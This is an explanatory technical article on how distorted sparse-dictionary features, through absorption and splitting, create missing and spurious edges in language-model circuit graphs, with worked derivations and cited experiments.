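# How distorted dictionary features cause missing and spurious edges in circuit graphs

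## What do the nodes and edges of a circuit graph stand for?

A circuit graph is a diagram of part of the computation inside a language model. Its nodes stand for pieces of information present while the model processes a text, such as "this word names a city". Its edges, drawn as arrows, stand for how one piece influences another, or influences the word the model produces next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, draw these graphs to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

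The nodes of a circuit graph come from a second network, the sparse dictionary, which breaks the model's internal state into many units called latents, only a few of which are active at any moment. An edge therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on the model. If the dictionary divides up the state badly, the graph may lack an edge for an influence that the model has, or contain one for an influence that it doesn't.

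### Activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by its activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer changes this vector in two steps. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network of artificial neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the existing vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) builds its method on this additive structure. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can ask how much each term contributed to any later computation.

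Individual neurons make poor nodes because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) repeats the usual explanation, which is that a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore look for concepts in directions in activation space. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation extends along that concept's direction. A "concept" here is something the model itself represents, such as that a token starts with the letter S. The latent that somebody has labelled "starts with S" is a separate thing, and most of the trouble with circuit graphs begins when the latent doesn't match the concept.

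### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The commonest sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Two equations define it, given here in a slightly simplified form of the notation in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, and f is a much longer list with one number per latent. The function σ turns negative numbers into zero, b and c are constant offsets, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x from the latents. Each latent has one row of the matrix E and one column of D. The row is its encoder direction, and the dot product of that row with x, plus the offset, determines whether the latent fires and how strongly. The column is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and the equations don't require it to be parallel to the encoder direction.

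Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make x̂ close to x while few latents fire. *LangFIR* (2026) describes the three usual ways of getting this sparsity. The first adds an L1 penalty, making the training loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The penalty grows with total latent activation, so a larger λ produces more zeros. The second, TopK, keeps the K largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. The third, JumpReLU, gives latents a threshold θ, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. At least in some cases, the choice of rule matters more during training than afterwards. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trains SAEs with a variant of TopK and then converts them into JumpReLU SAEs with a single threshold.

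The loss trains the SAE to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope that the latents will match things the model represents, but the loss has no term for this. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so each activation splits into x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error made up 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a small open model, even though the SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the activation.

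A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output, MLP(x), from its input x instead of reconstructing x. It therefore describes a step of the computation rather than a state. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted a transcoder because, with SAEs on either side of an MLP, an earlier latent influences a later one through the MLP's neurons, whose response changes with the input. A latent for Polish surnames might strongly affect a later latent on one sentence and not at all on the next, so no single number describes the connection. A transcoder avoids this problem by bypassing the neurons. Its latents seem no harder to interpret than an SAE's. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each kind, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

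Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads its input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, but a higher error of 21.7%. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts.

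### The weight of an edge

Take a source latent in one layer and a target latent in a later one, both at the same token. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the source contributes to the target

edge weight = a × (d · e)

where a is the source's activation, d its decoder direction and e the target's encoder direction. The activation changes from prompt to prompt. The dot product is fixed once the dictionaries are trained.

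Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. The source latent, labeled "starts with S", has an activation of 3 and the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). The target latent has the encoder direction (0.5, 1). The dot product of the two directions is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, and multiplying it by the activation gives an edge weight of 3. A second source latent, with activation 2 and decoder direction (0, −1), has an edge weight of −2, so it lowers the target's input. The dictionary also leaves an error of (0.2, 0.3), which contributes 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Ignoring offsets, the target receives 3 − 2 + 0.4 = 1.4, so it fires if its threshold is 1.

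Now suppose we change the dictionary but not the model. If the target's encoder direction were (0.6, −0.8), its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) would be zero and the edge would vanish. The edge would also vanish if the target stayed the same but the "starts with S" latent failed to fire on a token that does start with S, because a would be 0. The model would still write the vector 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8) to the residual stream, so some other latent, or the error, would have to account for it. The earlier dictionary affects how the target's total input is split among sources but not the total itself, so an edge lost this way generally reappears with a different source.

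Influence can also travel between tokens, through attention. Suppose the source is on an earlier token, and an attention head attends to that token with weight 0.5 and applies a matrix that swaps the two coordinates. The decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) arrives as (0.3, 0.4), its dot product with (0.5, 1) is 0.55, and the edge weight is 3 × 0.55 = 1.65. In general, we carry d through every route between the two latents, whether through attention or straight along the residual stream, and add up the results. This requires the routes to be linear. Attention isn't linear because its weights depend on the text, so Ameisen and colleagues hold those weights fixed at their values on the prompt.

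### Two ways of building a graph

Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt and usually a single output token. They run the model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace each MLP with the transcoder and, at every layer and token, add a constant vector equal to the transcoder's error. They also freeze the attention weights and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations. The result, which they call the local replacement model, exactly reproduces the original output on that prompt. It is linear between latents, so the formula above gives every edge.

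The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes. Each error node is one of the correction vectors. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the dictionary accounts for it. This is often acceptable. But on a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back past them.

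A better dictionary would shrink the error nodes, but even a flawless one would leave some gaps in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" leading to the output "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, because attention patterns are frozen. Inactive latents are also missing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents, and a graph of active latents omits the suppressed ones unless someone adds them.

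Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The procedure takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total for all edges entering the same node. In the example above, 3, −2 and 0.4 become shares of 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07. A node's influence is the product of the shares along a path from that node to the output, summed over all such paths. (If A is the matrix of shares, the sum A + A² + A³ + … equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which is quick to compute.) The procedure keeps the most influential nodes until they cover about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the strongest edges among them until these cover about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and the default of 80% left 55. The team calls its thresholds arbitrary,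 a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable. An edge missing from the graph may therefore only be weak. A mechanism spread over many weak edges is at particular risk of being pruned, as can happen under feature splitting, when several narrow latents share one concept.

The method of Marks and colleagues, sparse feature circuits, starts from a task instead of a prompt. They attach SAEs to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer, and keep the errors ε as nodes. They also need pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure m of the model's output, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the model runs on "The teacher" with that one node forced to the value it has on "The teachers":

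indirect effect = m(clean prompt, node set to its other value) − m(clean prompt)

Doing this for every latent would take too long. A faster estimate multiplies the gradient of m with respect to the node by the change in the node's value. Since this underestimates the effect in the earliest layers, the researchers average the gradient over ten points between the node's two values. For an edge from u to d, they multiply three things: the response of m to d, the response of d to u with every node in between held constant, and the change in u between the prompts. They average these estimates over the dataset and discard nodes and edges that fall below a threshold, such as 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges in one Pythia-70M circuit.

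An edge in an attribution graph measures how much the source node contributes to the target latent's input on one prompt, whereas an edge in a sparse feature circuit measures the source node's effect on the final output through the target, averaged over a task.

Marks and colleagues score a circuit C by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model, ∅ is the empty circuit, and m(C) is the average of m when every node outside C is held at its mean value. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. For completeness they compute the same ratio for everything outside the circuit, and here the ideal is 0, because nothing that matters should be left over. (In Ameisen and colleagues "completeness" is another quantity, roughly the share of influence that does not come from error nodes, and a high value is good.)

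In the conference version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested circuits for subject-verb agreement, leaving out the first third of each circuit because it deals with particular words. In circuits built from latents, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half of it. But the circuits labelled by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 and 223 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Most of the behaviour lies outside the graph that a person reads, so we should not conclude much from an edge that is missing from it.

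### Missing and spurious edges

Neither graph can be interpreted until its latents have labels. Researchers label a latent with a short phrase, based on the texts on which it fires and the output tokens it promotes. Once the latents at both ends of an edge have labels, the edge can be read as a sentence, called its stated reading, such as "because the token starts with S, the model was more likely to say Sally".

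A circuit graph has a missing edge when the model uses an influence between two concepts but the graph does not show it between the latents labelled with those concepts. A spurious edge is one whose stated interpretation describes an influence that the model does not use.

Both definitions use the nodes' labels to compare the graph with the model. An edge can therefore be missing even though the influence appears elsewhere in the graph, for example as an edge from an error node or from a latent with a quite different label. This happens in feature absorption, where a general latent does not activate on some cases of its concept because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there. An edge can also be spurious even though its weight is correct.

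Ameisen and colleagues encountered this last possibility in their own work on addition. Based on example texts, they thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which is a step toward such a sum. Its edge weights were already correct, so changing the label was enough to fix the interpretation.

A wrong edge weight is a different fault, which relabelling cannot fix. The error may come from the estimate, as when gradients are too small in early layers, or from the dictionary reaching the right output by a different route than the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into latents in layer 1. The single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents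 reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not. If the model does work as the single-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it, as Ameisen and colleagues concede.

This is why we must distinguish a graph's agreement with the dictionary from its agreement with the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the direct effects in an attribution graph as exact, given the frozen attention and denominators. This is true for the local replacement model. The error nodes guarantee that this replacement gives the same output as the original model, so the matching output is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, and that the difference would show only on unfamiliar inputs.

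Faithfulness, as Marks and colleagues define it, is a better check because it involves running the model itself with parts switched off. However, it tests a set of nodes and not the edges between them. It also doesn't test the labels, since shuffling every label in a circuit would leave the score unchanged. Testing an edge requires changing the source node inside the model and seeing whether the target responds.

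### Linear probes and latent-based probes

A linear probe can detect a concept without a dictionary. To train one, researchers record the model's activations x on labeled texts, for example harmful and harmless ones, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive for the harmful texts. This is also called a dense probe because it uses every coordinate of x. A latent-based probe is the same kind of classifier fitted to the latents f instead of x. It is often limited to k latents, which makes it a k-sparse probe, and with k = 1 it is a threshold on a single latent.

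Training fits a linear probe's direction to the task's labels, whereas the dictionary's latent directions were fixed before the task was chosen. A probe built on latents also has no access to the error ε. If a latent does not activate on some examples of its concept, the graph is missing an edge there and a monitor that relies on the latent gives no warning, but a linear probe on the same activations may still detect the concept. Comparing the two kinds of probe is therefore an indirect test of what the dictionary has lost.

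Probing cannot settle whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen trained small nonlinear probes on the last token of a prompt to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes did well on Llama-3 8B, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time.

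## How does absorption cut a pathway and credit the wrong latent?

Feature absorption can arise whenever one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so a model that represents both facts has two concept directions present on that token. If a dictionary had one latent for each fact, both would fire. Training tends to find a sparser solution, in which the specific latent, "short", also writes the "starts with S" direction, and the general latent, "starts with S", doesn't fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

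For the word "short", a circuit graph built from such a dictionary includes the specific latent but not the general one, even though the model's next step may depend only on the letter.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let p be the direction for the general concept and c the direction for the specific one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both have length 1, they are at right angles, and each concept is either absent or present with strength 1. If we ignore everything else the model represents about these words, the activation is p for "sand" and p + c for "short". No token has c without p.

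In a clean dictionary, the general latent reads and writes p, and the specific latent reads and writes c. On "short", both fire with activation 1, so the L1 penalty for this token is 2. If the specific latent writes p + c instead, it reconstructs the whole activation on its own, and the general latent must be inactive because otherwise the reconstruction would contain p twice. The L1 penalty falls to 1, and the reconstruction is as exact as before.

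The general latent must still fire on "sand" but not on "short", so its encoder has to tell p from p + c. If its encoder direction is αp + βc and its offset is b, then its input is α + b on "sand", which should equal 1, and α + β + b on "short", which should be zero or less. Subtracting the first condition from the second gives β ≤ −1. The offset can't separate the two inputs because it shifts both equally. The general latent therefore needs a negative weight on the specific concept, and the simplest encoder with this property is p − c.

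Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls all the way from the clean solution to the absorbed one. They describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1. The general latent reads p − δc and writes p, and the specific latent reads c and writes c + δp. On "short" the general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific latent at 1, and the sum of what they write is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c for every δ. The average penalty is

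(2 − δ) × (share of tokens with both concepts) + (share of tokens with p alone)

If 5% of tokens have both concepts and 20% have only the general one, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. As long as some tokens have both, more absorption always lowers the penalty.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even if the specific latent's decoder can't get longer as δ rises. If we force every decoder direction to have length 1, the specific latent must fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, and the penalty for "short" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The reduction is larger when the specific concept is the stronger of the two. If c is present with strength 8, the specific latent fires at 8 without absorption and at √65, or about 8.06, with it. Representing p this way adds about 0.06 to the penalty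 and removes the 1 that the general latent would have added.

The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss for one family of encoders and decoders, but not that training will produce absorption. Two later theoretical papers address this gap. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when a general concept is present exactly where one of its sub-concepts is, absorption patterns appear as partial minima of the training loss. Even careful training can get stuck at these points, because changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss. Its example is a latent for "Border Collie" alongside another that responds to the remaining dog breeds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning keeps a set of latents stable when switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged.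 "Starts with S" and "short" fail this condition, since a token that doesn't start with S can't be "short".

### Four concepts in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They gave four concepts perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and made each input the sum of the directions for the concepts present. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and each of the other three in 5%. They then trained an SAE with four latents, one for each concept, on 100 million inputs.

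When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. The researchers then changed the data so that the second concept occurred only where the first did, though still in 5% of inputs. The latent for the first concept kept the right decoder direction but fired only when the second concept was absent. The latent for the second concept now wrote the sum of both concepts' directions. The SAE still exactly recovered the other two concepts, which remained independent. Since the SAE, the penalty and the frequencies were the same, the implication between the first two concepts must have caused the change.

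Real activations are less regular, so the researchers loosened the set-up in several ways. When they let the general concept's strength vary, they found what they call partial absorption. With both concepts at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire. This happens because the specific latent writes p and c in a fixed proportion, so the general latent has to make up the difference when the true proportion varies. In a milder form, which appeared when the specific concept accompanied the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both.

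Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty either. A batch TopK SAE, trained on data with twelve concepts and limited to an average of two active latents per input, showed the same pattern. With absorption, one fewer latent has to be active, so the SAE can activate another to reconstruct something else.

### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues chose spelling for a test on a real model because the first letter of a word is never in dispute. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of another word. They recorded the residual stream at that last word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, using latents from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for this model.

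No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, the letter latents tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often. Absorption may explain the missed words, and the researchers examined one such word in detail.

In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on an average token, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 on that task. But it doesn't fire on the token "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word, and its example texts give no reason to label it with a letter.

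Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words. An edge weight is the product of activation and alignment, so these differences roughly cancel, and latent 1085 contributes about as much of the S direction on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words.

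The researchers then tested whether this small component affects the model's output. They set each latent to zero in turn, keeping the SAE's error in place so that nothing else changed, and measured the score of the right letter minus the average score of the other 25. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder and set the latent to zero again, there was no significant effect. So the model relies on the S component of latent 1085 to spell "short", not on whatever else the latent carries.

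A cosine of 0.12 means that for each unit along the probe direction, the decoder has about eight units in other directions. The mislabelling is understandable, since the label describes nearly all of the latent, but it leaves out the only part that matters for this output.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the letter the model would name by setting the original letter's latent to zero and turning on the latent for a different letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked reasonably well on average, but some tokens changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this split, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive does nothing. Other faults could also produce it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish absorption from them.

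### The absorption rate

To find out how common the problem is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. They first find the latents that jointly stand for a letter, since a large dictionary may have one latent for "L" and another for "l". To do this they train latent-based probes with one latent, then two, and so on, and accept another latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. They next collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent although the linear probe correctly detects the letter. On each such token they estimate the effect of ablating every active latent. They count the token as absorbed if the latent whose removal hurts the right letter most has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0. Then

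absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the linear probe gets right

The absorption rate was above zero in every one of the hundreds of SAEs the researchers tested. It was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with fewer latents active at once, and it varied widely from letter to letter. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

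This rate undercounts, as they acknowledge. It requires one dominant absorbing latent, so it misses tokens where two or three specific latents share the S direction. It requires the general latent to be entirely off, which excludes all the partial absorption seen in the toy model. And it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because around layer 18 attention moves the spelling information to the last token of the prompt, after which ablating anything on the word itself has no effect. The researchers suggest a looser measure, which replaces the ablation with the share of the activation's probe component that a latent supplies:

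share = (what the latent writes · probe direction) / (activation · probe direction)

This works in every layer and can add up several latents, but it no longer shows that the model uses what the latent writes.

Absorption explains only some of a latent's misses. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts a missed token as absorbed only if another latent fires on it in place of the general one, and finds that this holds for 19% of the tokens that the letter latents miss. The share varies a great deal by case. Among Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-" that a probe classified correctly but the letter's latent missed, only 7 of 327 were absorbed, which the paper attributes to the model encoding the first letter of these verbs weakly. In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and 486 of these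 were absorbed, 306 of them by one latent for "st". In an SAE with about 65,000 latents, a letter had around 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

If the model represents the letter but no latent writes it, the letter's direction ends up in the graph's error node, where the reader can see that something is unexplained. Absorption is harder to notice because it puts the same direction inside a latent with a plausible label.

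### What absorption does to a graph

What follows is a derivation and not a measurement. It applies the formula for edge weights to the absorption pattern in the toy model.

In this example, an early latent called the letter source writes p with activation 1, and a second early latent, the word source, writes c with activation 1. The activation in the middle of the network is therefore p + c, and an SAE decomposes it. The output reads only p, so in the model the letter source alone determines the output. We assume that every path to the output passes through the SAE.

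With a clean dictionary, both middle latents fire at 1. The edge from the letter source to the general latent and the edge from the general latent to the output are both p · p = 1. The specific latent's edge to the output is c · p = 0. The graph correctly shows a path from the letter source through the general latent to the output.

With absorption, the general latent's encoder is p − c, so its input is (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. It doesn't fire, so it is not in the graph. The specific latent reads c and fires at 1. It writes p + c, so its edge to the output is (p + c) · p = 1, but its edge from the letter source is p · c = 0.

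| Edge | Clean dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Letter source → general latent | 1 | no node |
| Letter source → specific latent | 0 | 0 |
| Word source → specific latent | 1 | 1 |
| General latent → output | 1 | no node |
| Specific latent → output | 0 | 1 |
| Total input to the output | 1 | 1 |

The graph gives the correct total but attributes it to the wrong source. Both edges on the path from the letter source to the output are missing. The edge from the specific latent to the output is spurious, since it would be read as "because the word is 'short', the model said S". A reader who traces the graph back from the output reaches the word source but not the letter source.

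The graph doesn't show the fault, because the reconstruction is exact and the error node is therefore zero. Adding the general latent back by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues do with suppressed latents, would help somewhat. The reader would see that it receives +1 from the letter source and −1 from the word source, which is strange for a "starts with S" latent on a word that starts with S. Merging the general and specific latents into one node wouldn't repair the path, because the letter source has no edge to any active latent in the merged node.

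Interventions on the model do expose the error. Suppose we remove the letter source. The model's activation becomes c, and the output, which reads p, falls to 0. The absorbing graph predicts no change, since it has no path from the letter source to the output. Rerunning the dictionary on the new activation also gives the wrong output, because the specific latent still fires and writes p + c, which includes the letter direction that the model's activation no longer has. Training never penalised this because "short" without an initial S doesn't occur.

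If we remove the word source instead, the activation becomes p and the model's output stays at 1, but the graph predicts that it will fall to 0. Rerunning the dictionary gives the right output in this case, because the general latent switches on and takes over. The graph doesn't include that latent because it was drawn from the latents active on the original prompt.

The same argument works for a transcoder, except that its latents write different directions from the ones they read. Suppose the MLP turns p into a new direction q and c into a new direction r, and the output reads only q. A clean transcoder has one latent that reads p and writes q and another that reads c and writes r. An absorbing transcoder has a specific latent that reads c and writes q + r. The edges are the same as in the table.

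Dictionaries at different layers can't reveal each other's absorption if they all absorb in the same way. A specific latent that writes p + c has an edge of (p + c) · c = 1 to its counterpart in the next layer, but it contributes (p + c) · (p − c) = 0 to that layer's general latent, which doesn't fire either. The graph then shows a chain of "short" latents leading to the output S. This is a problem for the method in *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a forum post that tried to detect absorption from causal effects. The method relies on the idea that a general and a specific latent never fire together but should affect some of the same latents in a later SAE. Those shared effects vanish if the later SAE has absorbed the same pair. In practice the method also picked out pairs unrelated to absorption, and its scores didn't separate absorbed pairs from the rest.

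### When the path is only weakened

Partial absorption leaves the general latent in the graph. When δ = 0.5, the general latent reads p − 0.5c and fires at 0.5. It receives +1 from the letter source and −0.5 from the word source. The general and specific latents each contribute 0.5 to the output.

These numbers still give the correct totals if we add the effects with their signs and both latents stay on. Raising the word source by 1 lowers the general latent by 0.5, which lowers the output by 0.5. It also raises the specific latent by 1, which raises the output by 0.5. The two effects cancel, as they should, because the word source has no influence on the output in the model. Raising the letter source by 1 raises the output by 1.

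Pruning, however, uses absolute shares, which don't reflect the cancellation. The letter source supplies two thirds of the absolute input to the general latent, which supplies half of the input to the output, so the letter source's influence is one third. The word source has the remaining two thirds. For any δ, the letter source's influence is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), or about 5% at δ = 0.9. Pruning can therefore remove the true path from a graph before the general latent stops activating entirely.

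The derivation assumed that the specific latent's encoder is c alone, which is what Chanin and colleagues found in their toy model. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* uses a different encoder in its theory, p + c with an offset of −1. This latent also fires at 1 on "short" and stays silent on "sand", and if its decoder is also p + c, the reconstruction is again perfect. But the letter source then has an edge of p · (p + c) = 1 to the specific latent, so the path survives but passes through a node with the wrong label. The word source has an equally strong edge to that node, so the graph still overstates the word source's role.

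Which encoder is more realistic depends on how the concepts are related. If the specific concept always implies the general one, reading c alone is enough. If the concepts only overlap, the dictionary may need a latent for the combination, which has to read both. The post's example is "deception" and "Monday", which a sparse dictionary might divide into deception on other days, Mondays without deception, and deception on Mondays. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* argues that real absorption is this kind of overlap, where neither concept contains the other. In its ordering of latents from general to specific, no absorbing latent lay below the general latent it replaced. If the paper is right, the letter source will often keep some connection to the output, and the complete cut in the table is the extreme case.

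In a real model, the ablations in the "short" experiment confirm that the specific latent has the edge to the output that the general latent should have had. The experiment doesn't show whether the path behind latent 1085 is cut, because that depends on the latent's encoder, and the similarity of 0.12 is for its decoder.

### How often does this happen in real graphs?

No published study appears to measure how many edges absorption removes from a circuit graph, for SAEs or for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the limitations of attribution graphs and give the example of a latent for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles, but they don't say how often absorption affected their graphs.

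Transcoders don't seem to be immune to absorption. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained both kinds of dictionary on the MLPs of the same models and measured first-letter absorption with a standard benchmark. They claim an improvement on absorption in the introduction, but in the results they report similar behaviour in SAEs and transcoders, with noisy measurements, and conclude that transcoders can show it just as much. This is expected in theory, because a transcoder changes what the dictionary has to predict but is still trained to be sparse. They ran no circuit experiments, so their result applies to latents and not to edges.

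*How do SAE circuits fail*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to a direct test. It used 5,000 prompts that ask for the first letter of a word beginning with E, with a 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE in layer 5. It estimated each latent's effect on the output by multiplying the latent's activation by the gradient. Averaged over all prompts, two latents had effects about ten times larger than any other, so a sparse circuit for this task would probably keep those two and drop the rest. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different latent had the largest effect, so the circuit would leave out the most important pathway.

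The decoder directions in the study are evidence against absorption, the obvious explanation. If the missing latents had absorbed the "starts with E" direction, their decoder directions should have been somewhat similar to those of the two main latents. Only 6% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main latent, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the SAE. The missing latents, which had taken over, were therefore less likely than a randomly chosen latent to be aligned with the main ones. By contrast, most absorbing latents in Chanin and colleagues' experiments had cosine similarities of 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe.

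The two comparisons differ somewhat because the forum study measured similarity to two latents, not to a probe, and those latents may not point along the direction that the model uses for the letter. The study also selected the latents by their effect on the output, so in a "failure" they may still have fired but had less effect than another latent. It suggests that backup latents could be raising the score of E when the main two do not. It also considered a kind of absorption in which one latent takes over another's effect on the output while both remain active, but found no theoretical reason for it, because it would not reduce the sparsity penalty. The study covers only one letter and one SAE, so it can't show how common such failures are. But it suggests that a graph can omit an important pathway on many prompts for reasons other than the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe.

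## How does splitting break one mechanism into many weak edges?

Feature splitting divides a concept among several narrower latents that together still cover it, whereas absorption leaves gaps in a latent's coverage. Chanin and colleagues found an example of splitting in the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2B, in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Two of its latents have encoder directions close to the linear probe for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". In a circuit graph, an edge from "starts with L" would become an edge from one or the other, whose label is narrower but still correct.

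The researchers detect splitting with the k-sparse probes from their absorption test. They count a latent as a further piece of the concept if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after seeing that clear splits produced jumps of 0.05 to 0.1. F1 rose sharply between one latent and two for L, but stayed almost level for N. By this measure, splitting was more frequent in SAEs with fewer active latents per token.

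The threshold also separates splitting from absorption. A latent for the single word "short" hardly changes the F1 score for S, so it counts as an absorber. The "st" latent described earlier covers many more words, so it would probably raise F1 enough to count as part of a split.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for splitting in a cross-layer transcoder using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general "say 'during'" latent would be active on all twelve, but every latent they found was active on only some, and latents became narrower as the transcoder grew. The test was small, and absorption could have silenced a general latent on some prompts. The model may also lack a general "say 'during'" concept, in which case the narrow latents may correspond to different reasons for choosing the word. Still, someone who compares the graphs for two of these prompts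 will find different latents promoting the same word, and may wrongly conclude that the model uses two mechanisms.

### Pruning on one prompt

Suppose seven nodes each carry 0.10 of the influence on the output and one mechanism carries the remaining 0.30. If a single latent represents the mechanism, that latent ranks first. Pruning to 80% of the influence keeps it and five of the other nodes, since 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.80.

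Now suppose that the dictionary has six latents for the mechanism, all active on this prompt, with an influence of 0.05 each. The other seven nodes rank above them and take up 0.70 of the 0.80, so only two of the six fit. Although the mechanism is the strongest in the model, the graph shows it as the two lowest-ranked nodes, with a third of its true influence.

Splitting weakens edges even faster, because it can divide both the source and the target. If each splits into six latents, and every source latent feeds every target latent equally, one edge carrying 0.30 becomes 36 edges carrying about 0.008 each. If pruning leaves two latents at each end, only four of the 36 remain, and together they carry a ninth of the original influence. The dilution would be milder if each source latent fed only its counterpart, such as capital "L" feeding only capital "L", because there would then be six edges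 carrying 0.05 each.

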